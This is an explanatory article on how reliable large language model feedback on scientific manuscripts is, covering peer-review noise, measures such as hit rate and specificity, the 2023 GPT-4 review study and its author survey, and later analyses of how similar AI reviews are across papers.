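# How reliable is feedback from large language models on scientific manuscripts?

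## What is LLM feedback on a manuscript, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text. When asked to critique a research paper, it returns a list of strengths, weaknesses and suggestions within minutes, and the list looks much like a human referee's report. Most studies of this feedback count the comments in it, where a comment is one criticism or suggestion about one aspect of the paper.

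The human counterpart to LLM feedback is peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before publication. A journal editor first screens the manuscript for scope, quality and technical requirements, then looks for reviewers with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, as Lee, Lee and Yoo describe for medicine in *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* (2025). Usually two or three reviewers submit reports. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, and a revised version may go through review again.

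In computer science, conferences matter at least as much as journals, and each has a single submission deadline. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them over the summer, and authors had a week to respond to the first reviews. Reviewers then discussed each paper under an area chair, a senior researcher who recommends a decision. The conference accepted 2,334 papers four months after the deadline.

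Authors and editors read the same report for different reasons. Authors want acceptance and advice they can use, as Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues note in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), while editors want to pick out sound, important papers that suit the venue.

A model can be used at three points in this process. Authors can get feedback on a draft before submitting it and ignore whatever they disagree with. A human reviewer can use the model while writing a report, to catch something they missed or make a harsh paragraph more constructive. The journal or conference can also commission a review from the model and include it in the material used to decide on the paper. All three have happened at large conferences. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues list a checklist assistant for authors at NeurIPS 2024, feedback to reviewers at ICLR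 2025 (another machine learning conference), and their own pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26, which attached one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers.

The damage a false comment does depends on who receives it. An author who knows the work will usually spot it and lose ten minutes. A reviewer who knows the work less well may copy it into a report. In an official review, it reaches an area chair who may not have read the paper closely, and the author has to use part of a short reply to refute it. Authors can decide for themselves where to upload a draft, but a reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a commercial chatbot exposes someone else's confidential work. Lee and colleagues point out that medical manuscripts often contain sensitive patient data.

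### From PDF to comments

In the simplest method, the single-prompt review, software extracts the text from the PDF and puts one instruction in front of it, and the model writes the whole review in one pass. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of the idea, used this method with OpenAI's GPT-4. That version of GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and output together, so the software kept only the first 6,500 tokens of title, abstract, captions and main text. The average ICLR paper fitted, at about 5,800 tokens, but the average paper from the *Nature* family of journals had about 12,400, so GPT-4 received only a little over half of it. GPT-4 received figure captions but not the figures. The instruction specified four parts for the review: significance and novelty,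 possible reasons to accept, possible reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement.

Some faults in such a review come from the software that passes the manuscript to the model and have little to do with scientific judgement. If the second half of a paper never reaches the model, the review may well list a robustness check as missing when it is on page 14.

A staged review system splits the work into steps and checks the draft before anyone receives it. The AAAI-26 system is a good example. In early trials, OpenAI's GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so a text-recognition program first converted each paper to markdown, a plain-text format that preserves formulas and table structure, and GPT-5 received both versions. It then went over the paper in five stages:

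- story: the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim
- presentation
- evaluations: baselines, datasets and statistics, with a tool for running Python code
- correctness: equations, proofs and algorithms, again with Python
- significance, with a web search for related published work

Another prompt merged the findings into a draft. GPT-5 then checked that draft against the paper and flagged unsupported claims, and a final prompt produced the revision. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as leaked author names, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

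*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes other designs, in which a lead model assigns parts of the review to specialists, such as one for the experiments and another for clarity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave each model a folder with the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, plus tools for opening and running them. They asked for at most five criticisms, each with quotations as evidence. People use "an LLM review" for all of these, and for the response to a PDF uploaded to a chat window, which is one reason results in this area seem to contradict each other.

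### Two comments on one paper

Take an invented paper on a phone app that reminds patients to take their blood pressure pills. The authors split 240 patients at random between the app and usual care, and after 12 weeks average pressure is 6 points lower in the app group. But 61 patients dropped out along the way, 44 of them from the app group, and the main result in Table 3 covers only the 179 who finished. One reviewer writes:

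> The evaluation could be stronger. The authors should add more detail on the methods and consider a larger and more diverse sample.

Another writes:

> Table 3 leaves out the 61 patients who dropped out, 44 of them from the app group. If people whose blood pressure stayed high tended to give up on the app, the 6-point difference overstates its effect. Could you repeat the comparison with all 240 patients in their original groups, explain how you filled in the missing readings, and report the result beside Table 3? The conclusion holds if the difference remains in that analysis.

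**Specificity** has two parts. A comment is paper-specific if it applies to this paper and would not fit most others, and it is located if it points to the passage, figure, table or analysis it concerns. The comment about a larger sample is neither, since it would suit almost any trial and doesn't point to any part of the paper. Some comments meet only one of the two conditions. "The labels in Figure 2 are too small" is located but would fit thousands of papers, while "the patients who gave up on the app may be the ones it failed" is paper-specific but has no location.

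Kuznetsov and colleagues measure something close to location, which they call grounding. They count pointers such as "Fig. 1" or "L105" in a review, and also have a model score each comment from 1 to 5. The count is easy to compute, but a reviewer could do well on it by adding figure numbers to empty remarks. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, partly addresses this problem because its definition also covers how clearly a comment identifies what is wrong with the part it refers to.

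**Actionability** is how far a comment tells the author what to change, where and how, and whether the author can feasibly make the change. *RbtAct* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write more usable reviews, rates this on a five-point scale. "Improve experiments" scores 1. A score of 5 requires a short plan with steps, locations in the paper, parameters or tests, and the outcome that would settle the issue. The dropout comment comes close to that. The scoring guide in *ActReview* (2026) also gives lower scores to suggestions that only say "add more details" without explaining how. The definition includes feasibility because a request for a second trial with 2,000 patients can be clear but useless for this manuscript.

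Another way to define the same quality is by how authors responded to a comment. For *GoodPoint* (2026), Mun, Jung and colleagues examined author replies on about 19,000 ICLR papers. They counted a comment as valid if the author agreed with it, and as actionable if the author promised a revision or deferred the point to future work. The advantage of this method is that the person who knows the paper best judges the comment. But it is probably too generous, because authors replying to reviewers want their paper accepted, and they often write "we leave this to future work" to politely avoid acting on a comment.

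Kim and colleagues define **correctness** and **importance** most carefully. A comment is correct if the issue it raises exists in the paper, rather than resting on a misreading, and if it makes its main point clearly. Only correct comments are rated for importance, which they call significance. The three levels are a concern that would meaningfully improve the paper if addressed, a marginal matter such as a typo, and a remark that the review would be better without. Comments that are at least marginal are then rated yes or no on whether the evidence offered is sufficient.

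These qualities have to be measured together. Suppose the app study had already reported the analysis of all 240 patients in a supplement. The dropout comment would then be paper-specific, located and actionable, but wrong, and a study that scored only specificity would still give it full marks. The comment about a larger sample can hardly be wrong, because nearly every trial would gain from more patients, so a study that scored only correctness would favour vague reviews.

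The **generalisability** of a study is how far its results, found with certain papers, venues and models, hold for others. This is a problem for research on LLM feedback because most of the data come from machine learning, where conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews. Many journals do not. Wu and colleagues say the concentration in machine learning and language processing limits their own survey's conclusions. Kim and colleagues say most of this research consists of AI researchers evaluating AI reviewers on AI papers.

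### Human review as a yardstick

Researchers often judge a model's comments by comparing them with those of human reviewers. They report a hit rate, the share of one reviewer's comments that another reviewer also made, or recall, the share of human comments that the model also made. Both measures use the human review as the standard, so their reliability depends on how good that review is.

NeurIPS has twice tested whether two committees reach the same decision on a paper. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process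 Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that when the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%.

The disagreement was greater among accepted papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees agreed mostly on rejections, which is easy when three in four papers are rejected. If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, the average rate for the duplicated papers in 2021, they would disagree on $2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35\%$ of them, and each would reject 77% of the other's choices. The real committees therefore did clearly better than chance, but they were still closer to the lottery than to perfect agreement.

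Where does the noise come from? Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality on which all reviewers of the paper agree, $b_j$ is how generous that reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once general generosity is out of the way, then, about half the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers did not share. Some of this is legitimate, since people differ on what counts as novel or interesting.

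Some of this disagreement comes from missed problems rather than differences in taste. When the 2021 chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs attributed the split to a borderline paper that could have gone either way in 48% of responses. But in other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work, that the other had missed. So when a model makes a comment that no human reviewer made, a hit rate can't show whether the comment is fabricated or identifies a real problem that those reviewers overlooked.

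According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of their kind. The paper used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often a second committee would have decided differently. It estimated disagreement on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. This is probably a little low, because for papers that reached a decision, the method gives 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the 2021 NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%.

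All of these figures concern verdicts at machine learning conferences. They don't measure agreement between reviewers' comments, since two reviewers can both recommend rejection for entirely different reasons. Still, the experiments rule out treating any one human review as the truth. They also mean that a model's overlap with a human reviewer is hard to interpret without knowing how much a second human would have overlapped. Even greater agreement would not show that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly, but wrongly, because both pick papers by the length of the reference list.

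Researchers can assess feedback without an answer key in three ways, each with drawbacks. They can ask experts to rate each comment, but this is slow and the experts sometimes disagree. In a study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists rating the same comments agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on importance, which had three levels, only 60% of the time. Researchers can also run a planted-error test, in which they insert a flaw into a paper and check whether the review finds it. They then know the right answer, but the flaw is artificial. Finally, they can use an AI judge, another language model that scores the reviews. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of papers, but Wu and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour longer text and certain styles.

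### Which model, and when

The models in these studies range from GPT-4 in 2023 to the frontier models of 2026, and they differ greatly. In the first big test, GPT-4 worked from at most 6,500 tokens of text. GPT-5, which wrote the AAAI-26 reviews in autumn 2025, could take in up to 400,000 tokens, as well as page images. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as agents that could open the authors' code. Lee and colleagues had only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare in January 2025, but they already warned that the timing of a study strongly affects its findings.

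The year of a study is not enough to interpret its results, because models of very different strength are in use at the same time. In one 2026 experiment, Mun and colleagues gave several models identical prompts and used an automated scorer to estimate the share of comments that authors would accept and act on. The estimate was 8.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 45.8% for GPT-5.2. Every reported result therefore needs to include the model and date, and preferably the set-up. In 2023, Liang and colleagues likewise asked readers to treat their results, from GPT-4 with one prompt, as a lower bound on what such feedback could do.

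## What did the first large test of GPT-4 feedback find?

Before autumn 2023, tests of LLM feedback were small. One used ten to twenty computer science papers, and another had ten participants. Liang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on almost 5,000 papers that already had human reviews and measured how often the model and the reviewers made the same criticisms. They also asked 308 researchers what they thought of GPT-4's comments on their own work. The preprint appeared in October 2023, and *NEJM AI* published an extended version in July 2024.

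The main sample had 3,096 papers with 8,745 reviews from 15 journals in the *Nature* family, and 1,709 papers with about 6,500 reviews from ICLR 2022 and 2023. The journal version also included 666 submissions to the life sciences journal *eLife* and a separate analysis of 425 health sciences papers from the *Nature* family. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the team used *Nature* and ICLR papers from 2022 onwards to make sure the model had not seen the reviews.

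### How the comparison worked

Two reviewers rarely phrase the same criticism in the same words, so somebody has to decide whether two comments make the same point. Liang and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4 as well, in two steps:

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 went through each review, human or machine, and listed the main concerns, with a short summary and the exact wording of each. The prompt asked only for potential reasons for rejection and told GPT-4 to ignore typos and requests for clarification. Praise and small corrections therefore dropped out of the study here.
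2. **Matching.** GPT-4 then received the lists from two reviews of the same paper and paired up the concerns that made the same point. It scored the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. Early trials showed that GPT-4 was too lenient, so the team kept only pairs that scored 7 or more. A score of 7 was for points that largely agreed but differed in some details.

The team then checked both steps by hand. For extraction, two members compared 639 reviews with GPT-4's lists of comments. They accepted 97.7% of the listed comments, and the lists included 96.0% of the comments that belonged there. The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 96.8%. For matching, three members judged 12,035 pairs of comments without seeing GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 found 87.8% of the matches they found, but they accepted only 77.7% of the matches it reported, for a lower F1 score of 82.4%.

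These errors probably make the published overlap figures a little too high. In the validation sample, GPT-4 found 882 matches where people found 780, or 13% too many. Four people later compared the reviews of 400 *Nature*-family papers by hand, and Liang and colleagues report that the overlaps were about three percentage points lower than the automatic ones, both between GPT-4 and a human and between two humans. GPT-4 could easily have favoured its own comments, since it wrote reviews and also did the summarising and matching. The similar drop in both overlaps suggests that any such bias was small.

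### Hit rate and recall in a small example

The main measure was the hit rate. If $A$ is the set of comments in the review under test and $B$ is the set in the review it is compared with, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Go back to the invented trial of a blood pressure app. Say a model makes four comments on it, one human reviewer makes eight and another makes five:

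| Model's comment | Did reviewer 1 make it? (8 comments) | Did reviewer 2 make it? (5 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| The main result leaves out patients who dropped out | yes | yes |
| Twelve weeks is too short | yes | no |
| The sample is too small | no | yes |
| The paper should discuss data privacy | no | no |

Two of the model's four comments match reviewer 1's, so its hit rate is 50%. Reviewer 1 made eight comments, so the model's recall is only 25%. If the model added six more comments that reviewer 1 didn't make, its hit rate would fall to 20% and its recall would stay at 25%. A short review of obvious points therefore tends to get a good hit rate, while recall tends to be good for a long review that raises every possible point.

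A model can also look better or worse depending on how many reviewers it is compared with. Here its hit rate is 50% against either reviewer alone, but 75% if matching at least one of them counts as a hit.

Liang and colleagues cut the first reviewer's list to the number of comments GPT-4 had made on that paper, so that length would not distort the comparison between humans. The results were similar without this control. With newer models, length makes a much bigger difference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5 on 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and 31 from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% and 33% of the weaknesses the human reviewers had raised, while a single human covered 27% and 14% of what the others had raised. But GPT-5 listed a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with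 11 for humans. When the team allowed each review only as many weaknesses as an average human reviewer raised, GPT-5 was about level with the humans.

### How often GPT-4 and the reviewers agreed

Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer slightly more often than a second human did, in every sample:

| Sample | Papers | GPT-4 against one human | One human against another |
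|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 3,096 | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 1,709 | 39.23% | 35.25% |
| *eLife* | 666 | 32.07% | 30.58% |
| *Nature* family, health sciences only | 425 | 31.48% | 27.91% |
| *Nature* family, matched by hand | 400 | 28% | 25% |

Of GPT-4's comments, 57.55% of those on the *Nature*-family papers and 77.18% of those on the ICLR papers matched a comment from at least one reviewer. These larger figures depend partly on how many reviewers a paper had.

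Two open models of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon, did much worse than GPT-4. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang's 2025 Stanford dissertation, reports that the team also tested them on 500 papers from each main source. Llama 2 had a hit rate of 7.5% on the *Nature*-family papers and 13.0% on the ICLR papers, and Falcon had 7.8% and 15.9%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 30.8% and 42.6% on the same papers.

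GPT-4's hit rate varied widely between journals, from 15.58% at *Communications Materials* to 39.16% at *Nature*. Agreement between human reviewers varied similarly (the correlation across journals was 0.80). A lower hit rate at one journal may therefore reflect less agreement among its reviewers rather than worse feedback from GPT-4.

At ICLR, agreement was highest on rejected papers. GPT-4's hit rate was 30.63% for papers accepted as talks (the top 5% of accepted papers) and 47.09% for rejected papers. The hit rate between two human reviewers also rose, from 23.54% for talks to 43.80% for rejected papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which both people and models notice. Reviewers may also list more objections to a paper they want to reject, which gives each of GPT-4's comments more chances to match.

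The figure for rejected papers is often misreported. The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers as 43.80%, but the body of the paper gives that figure for the overlap between two human reviewers. *Researchers Use GPT-4 To Generate Feedback on Scientific Manuscripts* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, repeated the error as "almost 44 percent". The *NEJM AI* abstract omits the figure.

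The *Nature* sample couldn't show the same pattern because it contained only accepted papers. These journals publish reviews alongside accepted papers if the authors agree, and about 46% of *Nature* authors had agreed by 2021. Liang and colleagues also warn that all the papers came from top English-language venues and may not represent the wider literature.

The *Nature* data have a further problem, because GPT-4 read the published papers while the reviewers had read earlier manuscripts. If the authors had fixed what the reviewers complained about, GPT-4 should have found fewer of the same problems. To check this, the team found 408 preprints posted within four weeks of the journal receiving the manuscript, so their text should match what the reviewers read. On these preprints, 55.4% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment from at least one reviewer, about the same as the 57.55% for published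 papers.

This was reassuring for the team's method but a bit strange, since one would expect GPT-4 to agree with the reviewers clearly more often on the unrevised text. Perhaps authors often resolve reviewers' concerns only in part, or perhaps many of the shared comments would apply after any revision, such as a call for more data. The two sets of papers differ, so the comparison can't show whether either explanation is right.

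### What GPT-4 missed and what it overdid

GPT-4's recall, the share of human reviewers' comments that it also made, was lower than its hit rates. For *Nature*-family papers, it made 11.39% of the comments raised by only one reviewer, 20.67% of those raised by two and 31.67% of those raised by three or more. At ICLR, the figures were 15.39%, 26.21% and 39.33%. GPT-4 was also more likely to repeat comments from the start of a human review, where people tend to put their main objections. It made 21.23% of the comments in the first quarter of *Nature*-family reviews and 16.74% of those in the second.

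Liang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tends to find the major issues. That's plausible, but reviewers may also agree on a comment because it is easy to make. Any reviewer can ask for a larger sample, but perhaps only one in three knows that a particular antibody is unreliable. Even among problems that at least three reviewers had raised, GPT-4 missed about two-thirds on *Nature*-family papers.

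GPT-4 made only 11.39% of the comments that a single expert raised, so an author who relied on it alone would have missed nearly nine in ten of them. The other human reviewers of the same paper hadn't made those comments either, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 reviews poorly.

To see what kinds of comment GPT-4 favoured, two researchers with a machine learning background sorted comments on 500 ICLR papers into 11 categories. The largest differences were these:

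- GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did.
- It asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often.
- Humans asked for ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, 6.71 times as often as GPT-4.
- Humans raised novelty 10.69 times as often.

Requests for experiments show the difference best. Anyone can ask for another dataset after reading the abstract, but to ask for a useful ablation, a reviewer has to know the parts of the method and suspect that one of them produces all of the improvement.

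The novelty figure is harder to interpret. GPT-4 had no search tool, so it couldn't compare a paper with work it didn't already know. But the prompt also gave novelty its own section, next to significance, and the extraction step kept only reasons for rejection. If GPT-4 mostly praised the novelty of papers, those remarks would not have been counted.

These tendencies are specific to GPT-4 with this prompt, but later models' reviews still emphasize different issues from human reviews. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with other methods, while the human reviews more often raised computing costs.

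### The shuffling test

A model could get a fair hit rate by writing the same safe review for every paper. To test for this, Liang and colleagues compared the human reviews of each *Nature*-family paper with GPT-4's review of a different paper from the same journal and broad category, such as biological sciences. If GPT-4's comments would fit any paper, the hit rate should hardly change, but it fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR, where they swapped reviews between papers from the same year, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

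(A figure caption in both versions gives the *Nature* result as a fall from 57.55% to 1.13%. This is the same test, but it counts a match with any reviewer of the paper instead of one.)

The shuffling test shows that GPT-4 did not give every paper the same review. It shows much less about whether individual comments were specific, because a comment can name a paper's topic and still say little about it. One GPT-4 comment that the team reprints from ICLR is a request for more details on the theoretical analysis of "connections between message passing and consistency constraints". This would match almost nothing in the reviews of other papers, so the test would treat it as specific. Without the technical terms, though, the comment is just "provide more details". The test also cannot check whether a comment points to a particular place in the paper.

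The matching instructions made the drop in overlap larger, because GPT-4 was instructed to pair only concerns with a significant degree of similarity and to avoid superficial matches. "Compare this with other methods for predicting protein structure" and "compare this with other methods for forecasting floods" are the same stock comment, but a strict matcher should not pair them. After the swap, about a tenth of the overlap remained at ICLR, against little more than a hundredth for the *Nature* family. Strict matching may be part of the reason, because ICLR papers are much more alike in subject and method.

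D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) independently tested the same GPT-4 method in *MARG*, as a baseline for their own system. Nine researchers in language processing and human-computer interaction rated its comments without knowing which system had written them. They rated only 40% of the comments as specific. The method produced an average of 3.9 comments per paper, of which they rated 0.3 as good. The group was small, and the test used different software to extract text from the PDFs, but the ratings were much lower than the shuffling test alone would suggest.

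Their automatic comparison helps explain the gap. For each matched pair, D'Arcy and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether the machine's comment was less specific than the human's, equally specific or more so. The method from the 2023 study had very high recall when vague matches counted, but recall dropped sharply when the machine's comment had to be at least as specific as the human's. In one pair they print, a reviewer complains that a paper on fair federated learning (a way to train a model on data that stays with its owners) has too few baselines, and names two that should be there. The machine's comment suggests comparing the method with existing methods, without naming any.

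### What 308 authors thought

Liang and colleagues recruited survey participants through mailing lists and by emailing people who had recently posted preprints in computer science or computational biology. Participants, who came from 110 US institutions, uploaded one of their own papers, received GPT-4's review by email and filled in a questionnaire for $20.

Of the 308 participants, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 19.8% found it unhelpful or very unhelpful. Half said they would use the system again, and 36.9% said they might. Almost two thirds (65.3%) thought the feedback included, at least to some extent, points that human reviewers overlook or underemphasise. One participant said GPT-4's feedback had suggestions to add a visualisation and discuss data privacy, both of which the human reviewers had missed.

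According to the abstract, 82.4% found GPT-4's feedback more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. This figure includes everyone except the 17.5% who chose the lowest option, "much less helpful than most". It therefore includes the 41.9% who found GPT-4 less helpful than many reviewers but more helpful than some. Together, these two groups make up the 59.4% who ranked it below many or most human reviewers.

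On specificity, the ratings were lower still:

| Compared with human reviews, GPT-4's feedback was | Share in the chart | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|
| much less specific than most | 35.1% | not given |
| less specific than many, but more than some | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| as specific | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| more specific than many, but less than some | 14.0% | 14% |
| much more specific than most | 0.3% | not given |

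About two thirds of respondents found the feedback less specific than many or most human reviews. The paper's text omits the largest group of respondents and presents the others as evidence that GPT-4 can write reviews that aren't generic.

The chart and the text of Liang and colleagues also differ slightly, and the chart is almost certainly right. With 308 people, its percentages correspond to 108, 101, 55, 43 and 1, which add up to 308. No whole number of people out of 308 gives the text's figures of 32.9% or 17.3%. For considerable or substantial agreement between GPT-4's main points and the authors' own view of their paper, the text gives 35%, but the chart's figures add up to 34.1%. None of this changes the findings.

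Participants mostly named the lack of specific, actionable feedback as a weakness. One called the reasons for rejection "too vague and not domain specific". Another said the feedback lacked the deep criticism of the paper's model design that a reviewer from the field would have offered. But participants also said that human reviewers' feedback is often generic.

The survey has clear limits. Its participants chose to take part, almost all worked in the US, and people who volunteer to try an AI reviewer probably like AI more than most. They also knew that GPT-4 had written the feedback, and they compared it with their general experience of peer review rather than with a human review of the same paper. The ratings are good evidence that many authors in 2023 found a free five-minute review worth reading, but weaker evidence of how it compared with a human one. Even this probably sympathetic group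 found the feedback vague, which makes that criticism more credible.

### Why agreement is not the same as being right

GPT-4 agreed with reviewers as often as they agreed with each other, but this headline result doesn't show that GPT-4 was as good as a reviewer. Suppose there are three stock complaints about a paper: the sample is small, the follow-up is short and a comparison is missing. Each of three reviewers makes a different pair of these complaints, then adds two points that no other reviewer has the expertise to make. Any two reviewers share one comment out of four, a hit rate of 25%. A model lists all three stock complaints and one comment that nobody else made. Its hit rate against each reviewer is 50%, twice the human figure, but its list includes none of the reviewers' six expert points.

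GPT-4's results look like a milder version of this. The model agreed with individual reviewers slightly more than they agreed with each other, and it was much more likely to raise a point that several reviewers had made than one that only a single reviewer had made.

Matching comments can also be wrong. In the app trial, a reviewer and a model might both overlook a supplement and request an analysis that it already contains, and this would count as a success in the hit rate. GPT-4 was at particular risk of such mistakes because it received only about half of the average *Nature*-family paper. The study did not measure how often its comments requested something that was in the missing half.

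It is just as unclear whether the comments that didn't match are good. Among GPT-4's comments, 42% of those on *Nature*-family papers and 23% of those on ICLR papers matched nothing a reviewer had said. D'Arcy and colleagues treat overlap as a lower bound on the share of good comments, but this is a little generous, since it holds only if the shared comments are good.

In later studies, experts checked individual comments against the paper being reviewed. Liang and colleagues suggested that future work plant errors in papers, such as typos, mistakes in data analysis and wrong equations, and test whether the model finds them.

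## Are the comments specific to the paper?

About two thirds of the authors who tried GPT-4's feedback in 2023 found it less specific than many or most human reviews. ICML, a large machine learning conference, treats this as a serious fault in a review. Its area chairs graded reviews from 0 to 6 in 2026. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the lowest grade was for "a generic review applicable to any paper", a short and dismissive review, or one that appeared to be written entirely by an LLM.

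Newer models write longer and more detailed reviews than GPT-4 did, but some still make comments that would fit many papers. How often they do so depends a lot on the model and the prompt.

### How alike are reviews of different papers?

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because the reviews are too similar to each other. They tested for this similarity in real reviews and in a simulation.

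The real reviews were all 75,800 from ICLR 2026, covering 19,490 papers. Reviewers don't reliably say when they have used a model, so the team used labels from Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. To check these labels, the team searched authors' public comments for complaints that a review was AI-written. Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that drew such complaints.

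For the simulation, the team picked 60 of the papers at random and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review each one, always with the same prompt.

To compare two reviews, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts that discuss similar things in similar language get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of reviews $r$ and $r'$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

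$$\text{sim}(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert r' \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. For a paper $p$ with $m$ reviews, the team averaged this over every pair of reviews:

$$\text{IntraSim}(p) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

For two different papers $p$ and $q$, with sets of reviews $R(p)$ and $R(q)$, they paired each review of one paper with each review of the other:

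$$\text{InterSim}(p,q) = \frac{1}{|R(p)|\,|R(q)|} \sum_{r \in R(p)} \sum_{r' \in R(q)} \text{sim}(r, r')$$

If one paper has three reviews and the other has four, InterSim is the average of 12 similarities. The team then averaged over all pairs of papers. In the simulation, they only compared reviews by the same model. For example, they compared GPT-5.1's review of one paper with its reviews of the other 59.

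InterSim matters more for specificity. Reviews of the same paper ought to have a lot in common, but reviews of unrelated papers have less excuse. The AI reviews had higher InterSim in both tests:

| AI reviews | InterSim | Above human reviews | Above human reviews, weaknesses and questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simulation | 0.646 | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulation | 0.553 | 17.6% | 22.7% |
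| ICLR 2026, labelled fully AI-generated | 0.486 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Human reviews scored 0.470 in the simulation. In the full ICLR data, the comparison group scored 0.467, but that group also included reviews people wrote with some help from AI.

The gap for GPT-5.1 is large. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and the similarity of GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers was about halfway between that and the figure for human reviews of different papers. The gap remained when the team dropped the summary and strengths, where one would expect most of the boilerplate.

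The gap was presumably so much smaller at the real conference because reviewers there used various models and prompts, whereas in the simulation each model followed one prompt and one fixed format 60 times. The comparison with humans is also a bit unfair, because it sets one model's habits against the combined output of many people. A single person who reviewed 60 papers would probably have favourite questions too, but ICLR reviewers are anonymous, so we can't check this in the public data. Still, the simulation is closer to what happens when a conference commissions its own AI reviews and runs one system on every paper, as AAAI-26 did.

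Baumann and colleagues also looked for phrases of at least six words that recurred across papers. GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used "how does the method handle" for 21.7%. The most common phrase in the human reviews appeared in only 0.5% of them.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the human figure comes from 2,000 reviews by many people. In a sample of 60 papers, a phrase that occurs only twice reaches 3.3%. The conference reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated also repeated themselves very little, and their most common phrase reached only 0.8%. So the phrase counts show that one model with one prompt repeats itself, not that AI reviews in general do.

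### A stock phrase can make a specific point

In the invented trial of the blood pressure app, a reviewer might ask, "How does the method handle the 44 app users who dropped out?" This question begins with the phrase Claude uses most often, but it addresses the trial's most serious flaw. The comment "Consider a larger sample" is generic, yet it is too short to count as a stock phrase in this analysis.

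Text similarity can't separate these cases well, because an embedding reflects wording and format as well as substance. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that two reviews could use similar language and still make different criticisms. Comparing only weaknesses and questions helps, but the phrasing of the questions still affects how similar the reviews appear.

High text similarity is compatible with the shuffling test, in which GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers almost vanished when its reviews were compared with human reviews of different papers. That test matched individual criticisms, so a model could start every question with the same five words and still pass if it ended each one differently. It could also pass by changing only the topic of a stock question. A reviewer who adapts a standard list of questions to each paper would be expected to show high text similarity and still do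 well on the shuffling test.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, compares the substance of reviews more directly. He had a model list every problem that each review raised and group the problems that were the same. In a sample of real conference and journal reviews, the problems shared by two reviews of the same paper made up about 11% of the shorter list, compared with 0.4% for reviews of different papers. Style hardly affected this measure. When a model polished human reviews or rewrote them from an outline, the overlap between reviews of the same paper rose by less than one percentage point.

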